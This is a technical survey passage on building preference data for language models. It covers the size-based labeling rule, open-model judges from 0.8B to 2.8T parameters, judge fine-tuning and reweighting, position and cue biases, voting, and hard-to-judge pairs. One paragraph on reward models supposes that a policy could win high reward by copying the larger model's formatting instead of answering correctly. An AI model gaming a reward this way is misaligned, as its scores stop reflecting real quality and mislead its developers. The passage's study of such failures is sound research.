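Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for logistic regression. Each model is a direction θ in a space of d features and answers a yes-or-no question according to which side of a boundary the input x falls on. An ideal direction θ\* gives the correct answers. A student θ₀ learns to prefer the answers of one teacher, θ_c, to those of a less accurate teacher, θ_r.

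For a single question, the student moves in proportion to (y_c − y_r)x, where y_c and y_r are the teachers' answers, coded as 0 or 1. Questions on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all questions, the student moves in the direction

θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

In this model, accuracy depends only on the angle to θ\*. Let α be the cosine of that angle, so that α = 1 is perfect and α = 0 is guessing. The better teacher has the larger cosine, so the difference between the two directions has a positive component along θ\*, equal to α_c − α_r. This holds even if both teachers are worse than the student. Training helps at first if

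(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

The left side is the useful signal. The right side is usually small when there are many features, because unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

For example, a student might be 80% accurate and its two teachers 70% and 60% accurate. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. With 2,000 features and randomly chosen teachers, the right side is typically about 0.01, positive or negative. Geng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. When these teachers disagree, the better one is right only about 61% of the time, so the student learns from very noisy labels.

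The student must also stop in time. If it kept moving in the same direction forever, its starting point would no longer matter, and in this example its accuracy would fall to about 57%, below that of either teacher. The setting is far simpler than a language model, and the theorem does not cover writing styles that happen to go with the larger model.

### Learning to recognize the author

That omission is the basis of an objection from October 2026. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that when two fixed models write every pair, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses a certain feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses, and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who saw only that feature could guess the label with accuracy

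½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the guess is right 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. When many models write the responses and the judge's labels depend only on quality, the habits of different models tend to cancel out.

Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute. Many models had written its responses, and a language model had ranked them. They replaced these with responses from only two models at a time and labeled each pair by the size of the models that wrote them. DPO on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. With the two-model data, the score fell by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs of models. Six other policies, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

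Length was one shortcut, since the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias, but on school mathematics problems a simple classifier could still distinguish the two models' responses using only formatting. Its AUROC was 83%, meaning that it ranked a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, its AUROC was 100%.

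Taking responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four policies. The largest improvement raised a gain of 0.8 points to 2.0, but the judged data still did much better. Curci and colleagues didn't have a judge relabel the two-model pairs, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the judge and how much from the more varied responses. Geng and colleagues did have a judge relabel two-model pairs, and found no improvement from it.

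It is still unclear why the rule worked so well in one study and so badly in the other. Geng and colleagues also matched the original data with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy, scoring 55.0 against 54.8, so the choice of Tülu 3 isn't the whole explanation. The difference may come from how strong the models that wrote the responses were relative to the policy. Across 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, Geng and colleagues found that policies improved as the quality gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, perhaps because DPO trained the policy to avoid responses better than its own. Some of the smaller models that wrote responses for Curci and colleagues may also have been stronger than the policies being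 trained.

### Size labels in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute adopted the method in its next major release, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). It used DPO on up to 200,000 pairs to train the Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred responses, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the rejected ones. Few open reasoning models existed, so a varied pool like Tülu 3's was hard to assemble. Training the policy further to imitate the larger model's reasoning had made it worse, but DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Think model's average over 17 benchmarks from 62.2 to 64.3. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7, while its IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

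For the Instruct models, which answer directly, the developers combined pairs labeled by the size rule with pairs labeled by a judge and found that each kind added something the other didn't. The institute had also taken part in the work on the size rule, so its use of the rule isn't an independent endorsement. But the combination suggests that even developers who trust the rule see a use for a judge.

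### A strong judge or a strong teacher?

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues had already questioned how much a strong judge contributes. They noticed that popular open recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the answers for supervised fine-tuning but GPT-4 to label the preference pairs. The improvement from preference training might therefore come from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5, rather than from the use of preference labels.

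They fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used the other 90% for DPO with labels from GPT-4. For most models, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any preference labels, matched or beat this result for every model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and labeled the pairs, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

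The test should have favored preference training, because the model that labeled the pairs also decided the win rates. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a language model may need more computation to compare two long responses than to write one. A developer with access to a strong model can therefore save computation by having it write answers instead of judging them.

The study tested only strong judges, so it doesn't show whether a weaker one would have done as well as GPT-4. However, one response in each pair came from the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers, and the other came from the much weaker policy. Always picking the stronger model's response would presumably have given many of the same labels.

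Geng and colleagues' result limits how far this conclusion extends. Tülu 3's starting policy had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, yet preference pairs from two small Qwen models raised its average score by 6.2 points. Preference training can evidently still help after fine-tuning on good data. Sharma and colleagues measured only chat win rates, which could easily miss gains like Tülu 3's 11.4 points on MATH and 7.4 on GSM8K.

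### From DPO policies to reward models

All these experiments trained policies with DPO. Lambert and colleagues also trained a reward model on one of their preference datasets and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting policies scored about as well as those from DPO, or slightly worse, but training them took 28 hours on two machines instead of 4 hours on one. They trained that reward model only once, without tuning it, and didn't compare judges.

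During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores responses that all come from the same policy, so they are usually closer in quality and harder to judge than the paired responses in these datasets. The size rule can't label such pairs because both responses come from the same model.

If every training pair comes from the same two models and formatting perfectly separates their responses, a reward model can also bring its training loss close to zero without learning to recognize correct answers. It would still be very accurate on held-out pairs from those two models, and the policy would then get high scores by copying the larger model's formatting. Curci and colleagues saw a milder version of this in DPO. Policies trained on two-model data ranked their training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than policies trained on judged data, but their benchmark scores improved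 less.

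## Open models as judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

The Tülu 3 comparison used five large, capable models as judges, so it couldn't show at what size a judge becomes too weak to be useful. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same preference pairs to 21 models that anyone can download, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. In the model family with the most sizes, prompted judges improved with size up to 27 billion parameters and then stopped improving. Training mattered about as much as size, because a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on existing labels was as accurate as the largest prompted one.

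### One test for 21 judges

The 50,013 pairs come from 17 public datasets, including chatbot comparisons, summaries and forum answers. People labeled nine of the datasets, language models labeled two, and the other six are benchmarks with their own reference labels. Cao and colleagues set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing and dropped the ties, which left 11,765 test pairs. Each judge saw each pair in only one order and picked the better response. An answer that the software couldn't read counted as an error.

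The table shows each judge's label accuracy over all the test pairs. The last column shows the accuracy gain per doubling of total parameters, compared with the next smaller judge in the same family and generation. B stands for billion and T for trillion.

| Judge | Total parameters | Label accuracy | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 59.3% | 8.6 |
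| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 63.8% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 70.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 69.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 69.1% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 71.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7B | 58.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 14B | 64.5% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32B | 65.3% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 291B | 67.2% | – |
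| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7T | 69.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27B | 67.2% | – |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26B | 69.2% | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 71.6% | 9.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109B | 66.9% | – |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400B | 67.5% | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24B | 65.2% | – |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30B | 69.2% | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8T | 72.7% | – |

With this many pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The Qwen3.5 family has the most sizes. Its accuracy gains shrink quickly at first, then hold at about 2.5 points per doubling from 4 to 27 billion parameters. The two larger Qwen3.5 judges are less accurate than the 27B one. The R1-Distill judges, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, stop improving at about 14 billion parameters and at a lower accuracy.

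Across families, a model's generation often matters more than its size. Gemma-4-31B is 4.4 points more accurate than Gemma-3-27B, which is almost as large. Gemma-4-31B is also within about a point of Kimi-K3, which has 90 times as many parameters.

### Why the curve bends at 27 billion

The two largest Qwen3.5 judges are mixture-of-experts models with only 10 and 17 billion active parameters (the number after the A in their names), while the 27B judge uses all of its parameters. Ordered by active parameters, the top of the family looks much more regular:

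| Judge | Active parameters | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10B | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17B | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 70.8% |

Active parameters seem to predict these judges' label accuracy better than total parameters do. The 397B judge, with 17 billion active parameters, scored 69.1%, which matches the prediction from a line through the 9B and 27B judges. The two Gemma 4 judges have 26 and 31 billion total parameters, and the table shows a gain of 9.5 points per doubling of that total. But the smaller judge has only 4 billion active parameters, and the gain per doubling of active parameters is 0.8 points. Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, and their accuracies differ by only 0.6 points. Total parameters still matter somewhat, since the 122B judge scored 2.3 points higher than the 9B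 judge with nearly the same number of active parameters.

The selection of pairs may also have favored the 27B judge. Before comparing the judges, Cao and colleagues screened the collection using judgments from Qwen3.5-27B that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. This probably removed pairs that were hard for that judge. The screening can't fully explain the result, because Gemma-4-31B wasn't used in it and also did better than the two larger Qwen judges.

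Two datasets distort the curve further. On pairs of summaries, the 4B judge matched only 33.7% of the labels, far below chance, while the 2B judge matched 54.5%. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the 122B and 397B judges scored about 51% and the 2B judge scored 65.0%. The cause is unclear, though unreadable answers, which count as errors, might explain scores this low. Without these two datasets, the 4B judge scores 67.5%, the 9B 69.3%, the 27B 71.8%, the 122B 70.9% and the 397B 70.8%. Excluding them reduces the gain between 4B and 27B from 2.5 to about 1.6 points per doubling of parameters, and the larger judges trail the 27B judge by about one point instead of nearly two.

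Size matters even less on large collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. On one from the public voting site LMArena, the 4B judge scored 63.6% and Kimi-K3 scored 64.0%. Averaged over this dataset and two similar ones, the 4B judge scored 61.7%, the 27B judge 65.0% and Kimi-K3 66.0%. Disagreement among annotators probably hides some of the improvement. The gains from size were much larger on several benchmarks whose pairs have checkable answers. On the Anthropic data, Kimi-K3 matched 64.2% of the human labels. Afzali and colleagues' trained OPT-125M judge did at least as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, though on different test pairs from the same source.

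Whether a larger prompted judge is worth the extra computation depends on the kind of errors it avoids. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, a reward model would need about 2.3 times as many pairs labeled by the 4B judge as by the 27B judge, but the 27B judge needs nearly seven times as much computation per pair. If the errors were random and generating responses took little computation, the 4B judge would be the more efficient choice. Cao and colleagues measured only label accuracy, so nobody knows whether reward models trained on these labels would follow the rule.

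### Position bias in the smallest judges

The rule doesn't apply to the two smallest Qwen judges without some correction. Cao and colleagues also asked each judge which response had more of a given attribute, such as clarity or detail, and asked every question with the responses in both orders. The 0.8B and 2B judges chose the second response about 80% of the time, regardless of which response it was. Several years earlier, PaLM 2 XS had also favored the second response.

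A judge's answer to an attribute question is usable only if it names the same response in both orders. The 0.8B judge gave usable answers to 16.5% of the questions and the 2B judge to 10.6%, compared with 27% to 64% for the other 19 judges. Some unusable answers are harmless, because two responses may not differ in humor or politeness. But a judge that always gave a definite answer, and picked the second response at random 80% of the time, would name the same response in both orders 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The two small judges fell below 32%, so their answers depended very heavily on position or they often gave no definite answer.

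Position bias may also explain part of the steep rise in accuracy between 0.8B and 4B. The overall verdicts come from showing the responses in a single order, so any bias fully affects the accuracies in the table. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, would probably help the smallest judges most. But averaging can't make a judge able to tell the responses apart, and the 0.8B judge's accuracy of 47.9% gives little sign that it could.

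### A trained 4B judge against a prompted 27B judge

Cao and colleagues then adapted four of the judges to the datasets' own labels. They compared fine-tuning each judge with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, with reweighting, which needs less compute and leaves the judge unchanged. They used either 256 labels per dataset or all 35,156 training labels for each method, and tested on the same pairs as before.

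| Judge | Prompted only | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 73.5% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 68.5% | 70.2% | 72.0% |

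Fine-tuned on all the labels, the 4B judge was 2.1 points more accurate than the prompted 27B judge and about level with Kimi-K3. Fine-tuning also reduced the advantage of size. Between 4B and 27B, each doubling in size added 2.5 points for prompted judges but only 1.0 point for fine-tuned ones, which is close to the earlier results for trained judges of 0.5B to 7B. Much of a larger prompted judge's advantage may therefore come from better guesses about which standards the annotators applied, and a smaller judge can learn those standards from examples.

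Fine-tuning probably improved the 4B judge partly by correcting its poor accuracy on summaries, which reweighting raised from 33.7% to 61.1%. If fine-tuning raised it by the same amount, that would account for 2.3 of the judge's 9.2-point gain. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning condition only once and adapted the judges to each dataset separately, so the test pairs closely resembled the training pairs. After similar training, Afzali and colleagues' small judge did poorly on new responses from a policy. With only 256 labels per dataset, fine-tuning hardly helped the 27B judge and made two of the others worse.

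In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found another case where training mattered more than size. They trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three stages: imitation of written judgments, DPO to reduce biases such as those toward position and length, and reinforcement learning for consistency. On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the 8B judge agreed with people on 76.8% of examples, up from 69.6% before training. A prompted Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters reached 72.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, reached 64.8%. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size among the trained judges either, as the 4B judge scored 69.3% and the 2B judge 71.5%.

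### Reweighting a judge's opinions

Reweighting starts from the idea that a judge may notice the right things about two responses but care about them in the wrong proportions. Cao and colleagues asked each judge to compare the responses on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders. An attribute gets the value +1 if the judge finds more of it in response A both times, −1 if it finds more in B both times, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicts the reference label from these values:

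P(A is labeled better) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is an attribute's value, each w is that attribute's weight, and b is a constant. Only the weights and the constant are learned from the dataset's labels.

Suppose a judge finds A more correct and B both more detailed and longer. With weights of 1.2 for correctness, 0.3 for detail and −0.5 for length, and b = 0, the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the probability that A is better is 80%. If another dataset's annotators like length, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, the same findings from the judge produce a sum of −0.2 and a probability of 45%, so B is preferred instead.

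Judges can agree about the attributes of two responses and still disagree about which response is better. When 19 judges compared two home workout plans, 8 preferred plan A overall and 11 preferred plan B. All 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight rated A more insightful. Over the whole collection, pairs of judges that disagreed about the better response still gave the same answer to 85.9% of the attribute questions that both had answered consistently.

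That figure overstates how similar the judges are. Both judges had a consistent answer to only about 22% of the attribute questions in these cases, and agreement falls to 69.5% when the answers come from a single order. Agreement is also lowest for some of the most important attributes, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for whether the final answer is correct. So judges also differ in what they notice, and a larger judge could well notice more.

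Reweighting improved all 21 judges. Mean accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, with every dataset weighted equally, so these averages differ slightly from those in the tables. One benchmark, RM-Bench, inflates the mean gain, which is 4.0 points without it. In the version Cao and colleagues used, the correct response is always the plain one and the wrong response is more heavily formatted and nearly always longer, so the regression could score well by picking the plainer response.

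The results by size suggest which problems reweighting can fix:

| Qwen3.5 judge | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.6% | 57.2% |
| 2B | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| 4B | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| 9B | 67.9% | 71.5% |
| 27B | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| 122B | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| 397B | 70.7% | 76.2% |

After reweighting, the 397B judge is slightly ahead of the 27B one. Its lower accuracy as a prompted judge therefore came at least partly from its priorities, or from how it gave its overall verdicts, and not from a weaker grasp of the responses. But the 2B judge is still almost ten points behind the 4B one. Reweighting can't recover information that is missing from a judge's attribute answers.

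Reweighting also takes a lot of computation. It requires 174 questions per pair (87 attributes in two orders). A version with only the six most heavily weighted attributes requires 12 and kept most of the gain, bringing the 4B judge to 68.6%. But asking a 4B model 12 questions takes more computation than asking a 27B model one, and the 27B judge scored 70.8% with no labels. Naming the same six attributes in the prompt takes one question and raised the 4B judge to 66.8% and the 27B judge to 73.3%. With thousands of labels, fine-tuning the small judge looks like the better choice, because it then needs only one question per pair. Reweighting makes more sense with a few hundred labels, where it outperformed fine-tuning for all four judges.

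### An 8B judge that learned what people like

The largest prompted judges can also be beaten on questions of taste. Some companies now insert advertisements into chatbot answers, and in *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer them to appear. For each of 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. In half of the comparisons, a label marked the advertisement as sponsored. Annotators compared two placements at a time on six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly and which they prefer overall, and could answer A, B or tie. They made 18,576 judgments in total.

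Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to predict these judgments from instructions alone. They also trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on part of the human data and tested it on other conversations. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Judge | Sponsored label shown | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight prompted judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Worst of the eight prompted judges | 44.0% | 46.2% |
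| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best prompted judge with the label, and GPT-5.4 was the best without it. Before training, Qwen3-8B was worse than all eight prompted models, so capability did help the prompted judges. After training, it beat all eight, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

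The prompted judges were mostly wrong about where in an answer people prefer advertisements. People preferred unlabeled advertisements late in the answer and labeled ones at the end. Almost all the prompted judges favored the end for both, some much more strongly than people did. In a statistical model that divides preference among the four positions, the end position received 85% of Claude Opus 4.6's preference for labeled advertisements, compared with 36% of people's.

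This is a narrow test of judging ability because it has only six pairs of positions and six questions. A judge could do fairly well by memorizing which position people usually favor on each question. Qwen3-8B could learn these preferences from its training examples, while the other judges had no examples. Giving the other judges a few sentences describing the annotators' preferences might have closed much of the gap. The experiment still fairly represents a common situation, in which a developer has a few thousand human labels for a specialized product and must choose between training a small judge and prompting a large one.

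### Which biases shrink with size?

A reward model can learn a judge's errors when they share a cause. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested for twelve such causes. They took pairs of responses that people had labeled and added a misleading cue. For example, they rewrote the worse response to include citations, attractive formatting or a more confident tone, or told the judge that 90% of people preferred it. They measured bias as the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the cue was added. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and the cue overturns 20 of those verdicts, the rate is 25%.

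Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as two kinds of judge. One writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and the other outputs a score, like a reward model. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds, with and without the misleading cues. The bias rate fell noticeably as the verdict-writing judges grew, but stayed low and almost flat for the scoring judges. The paper plots these trends without listing the values, so readers can't calculate a gain per doubling of model size.

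All of these judges were trained against the same kinds of cues, which limits what we can conclude from the flat line. At 7 billion parameters, a scoring judge had a bias rate of 33.3% with ordinary training and 12.2% with the special training. Once training has removed most of a bias, a larger model has little room to improve. Reward models with ordinary training might still become less biased as they grow.

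The special training may also have overcorrected. The 7B scoring judge was right on 75.5% of the original pairs but on 80.5% of the pairs with misleading cues, even though the cues were meant to make the task harder. It has probably learned to count the cues against an answer, and a reward model that does the same could penalize a good answer for citing its sources.

Reward models with the same accuracy can differ in bias. Two publicly available models, both with 8 billion parameters and based on Llama 3.1, were each right on 83% of the original pairs. The cues overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to larger and cleaner training data.

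### Position flips and prompt wording

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested prompted Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The biggest improvement again came at the low end. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% at 1.7B to 61.7% at 4B and 67.8% at 32B. Each doubling of judge size added about 12 points between 1.7B and 4B, and about 2 points after that. On LMArena votes, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.8% over the whole range. On PandaLM, it was 77.9% for the smallest judge and 76.9% for the largest.

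Only the gains from 1.7B to 4B on LLMBar and LMArena were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gains at larger sizes may still be real, because 419 pairs are too few to detect an improvement of two or three points. Noisy labels do not explain the flat result on PandaLM, because human annotators there agreed with one another much more often than the best judge agreed with them.

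On LLMBar, the 1.7B judge changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the responses swapped places. The least biased judges in the study, several versions of a much larger model called MiniMax-M2, still did so on 11.7% to 14.7% of pairs. Across all eight judges in the main comparison, more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that does so on 32% of pairs can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders.

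Position bias also depends on how similar the two responses are. In the advertising experiment, the responses differed only in where one short passage appeared. Even the most stable of the eight prompted judges gave inconsistent answers on 24% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped, and the average was 31%. Capable judges have less position bias on most pairs, but they still show it when the responses differ very little.

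Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt seems to follow size even less closely. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. In one of the four tasks, for instance, the judge had to say whether a statement was "factually correct" or whether it was "accurate". They put each version to the judge twice, because a judge may also change its answer when nothing has changed. The effect of wording is then

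agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

If a judge gives the same answer 97% of the time when the wording stays the same but only 91% of the time when it changes, the effect of the wording is −6 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret this effect for judges that repeat their answers less than 90% of the time, because those judges' agreement is already too low to fall much further.

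Rewording reduced agreement somewhat on all four tasks. The drop was about three times the next largest when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, so choosing between two responses is probably a safer format for preference labels. Within a single model family, parameter count did not predict how stable a judge would be. This may be because the stability measure doesn't account for accuracy. A small judge that nearly always picks the second response will look very stable because its answer rarely changes with the wording.

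### Why voting adds so little

If small judges are cheap, a developer might ask one several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is right with probability p, and three of its verdicts are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The 4B judge is 61.7% accurate on LLMBar. If its answers were independent, a majority vote over three of them would be 67.2% accurate, and a vote over five would be 71.2% accurate. The five-answer vote would then be more accurate than a single answer from the 32B judge.

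Yang and colleagues found almost none of this gain, because the votes were far from independent. They sampled several votes from the same judge, with some randomness in its output, and estimated the correlation ρ between its errors. This correlation is 0 if one error on a pair makes another no more likely, and 1 if the judge always repeats its vote. For the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97.

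To predict the effect on voting, they assume that each pair has its own probability q of a correct verdict, and that q varies from pair to pair according to a beta distribution with mean p. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. The judge gets some pairs right every time and others wrong every time, so more votes only repeat what the first one said. For three votes, the gain in this model works out to

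p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

The first part is the gain from independent votes, and the last factor is the fraction of that gain that remains. At ρ = 0.95, that factor is about 0.001, so the 4B judge's gain of 5.5 points shrinks to less than 0.01 points. At ρ = 0.7, roughly the value for the MiniMax judges, about 5% of the gain remains. Yang and colleagues checked the model's predictions against the accuracy of real juries. On LLMBar, the median error was 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

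Their main example, a 1.7B judge, is odd because its single verdicts were wrong more often than right. It scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, but its errors were correlated, which prevented that drop. Voting is the wrong remedy for any judge with accuracy below 50%, however correlated its errors are.

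Juries of different models in the Qwen3 and MiniMax experiment also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In the advertising experiment, a majority vote of all eight prompted judges did worse than the single trained Qwen3-8B. Most of those judges preferred advertisements at the end, so the vote couldn't correct that error.

Yang and colleagues also had judges debate one another over several rounds. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, reached a final accuracy of 89.7% on LLMBar when paired. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so adding the small judge brought no measurable gain. The debate results are also hard to trust because the software filled in a default verdict when it couldn't read an answer and didn't record how often this happened.

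A reward model won't necessarily learn a judge's errors, even if the judge's repeated votes on each pair are strongly correlated. A judge may make the same mistake every time it sees one pair and an unrelated mistake on the next. Training on many pairs can average out such mistakes, but voting repeatedly on the same pair can't. For a judge as repetitive as these Qwen3 models, one label on each of five pairs is much more useful than five votes on one pair, as long as generating new responses takes little compute. Judging the same pair in both orders is the exception, because the second vote can cancel some of the first vote's position bias.

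## Pairs that are hard to judge

On many collections of human preferences, a prompted judge with 4 billion parameters scores within a few points of judges many times its size. These scores are averages over pairs of very different difficulty. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test set are easy. A small judge that gets 90% of the easy pairs right and guesses on the hard ones scores 82%. A large judge that gets 92% of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones right scores 89.6%. The averages differ by less than 8 points, although the judges are 30 points apart on the hard pairs.

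How much a wrong label matters depends on why the pair is hard to judge. If the two responses are about equally good, a wrong label does little damage. But one response may be much worse because of an error that is hard to see, such as a wrong sign halfway through a calculation. A wrong label then trains the reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one.

### Pairs that differ only in correctness

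In 2024, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues released JudgeBench, a benchmark built from difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They had one model answer each question several times, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, style is little help in telling which is correct, and a judge may have to solve the problem itself. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, did only slightly better than guessing.

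In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested much newer judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 313 human-labeled pairs from MT-Bench. The table compares Kev-4B, a judge with 4 billion parameters, with two commercial models that answered without reasoning first.

| Judge | MT-Bench (human preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 80.2% | 66.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% | 70.1% |
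| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.4% |

Kev-4B is 3 points behind GPT-5.6 on the human preferences in MT-Bench and 18 points behind on correctness. Noise in the human labels probably explains part of why the MT-Bench gap is smaller, but not all of it. If only 75% of those labels were correct, an 18-point gap would still show up as 9 points. Most MT-Bench pairs apparently don't require the ability that Kev-4B lacks.

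In another of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 first reasoned about each JudgeBench question and wrote a short reference answer. Kev-4B then only had to decide whether each response's final answer agreed with the reference, and its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. So Kev-4B can usually recognize a correct answer when it has a reference, but often can't work out the answer itself.

Giving a small judge a reference answer could be practical when there are many responses to the same prompt. For a single JudgeBench pair, writing the reference and running Kev-4B costs about two-thirds as much as having GPT-5.6 reason and judge directly, which is 93% accurate. With sixteen responses per prompt, it costs about one-seventeenth as much. In that setting, on questions with a single answer, Kev-4B ranked a correct response first 87.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6. The method works badly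 when there are many good answers. On tasks with precise instructions, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the reference lowered Kev-4B's accuracy from 45% to 28%.

### Pairs that annotators are unsure about

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by the human annotators' confidence in each choice, which OpenAI's summarization dataset records on a scale from 1 to 9. The judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, labeled pairs less accurately as the annotators' confidence fell. A reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on AI labels also did worse on the low-confidence pairs.

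Part of this decline must come from the human labels, since unsure annotators make more mistakes. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of pairs at every level of annotator confidence. If 95% of the high-confidence labels and 65% of the low-confidence ones are correct, the agreement formula gives measured accuracies of 81.5% and 60.5%, a fall of 21 points even though the judge does no worse. JudgeBench avoids this because its reference labels come from known answers. Lin and colleagues also tested only one size of judge, so their curve doesn't show whether a larger judge helps most on the hard pairs.

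One training method reduces the need for a judge by prompting a model for deliberately good and deliberately bad responses. An easy pair contains one of each, so its label is known in advance. A medium pair contains one of these and an ordinary response. Only the hardest pairs, which consist of two ordinary responses, go to the judge. The reward model trains on the easy pairs first, then the medium ones, then the hardest.

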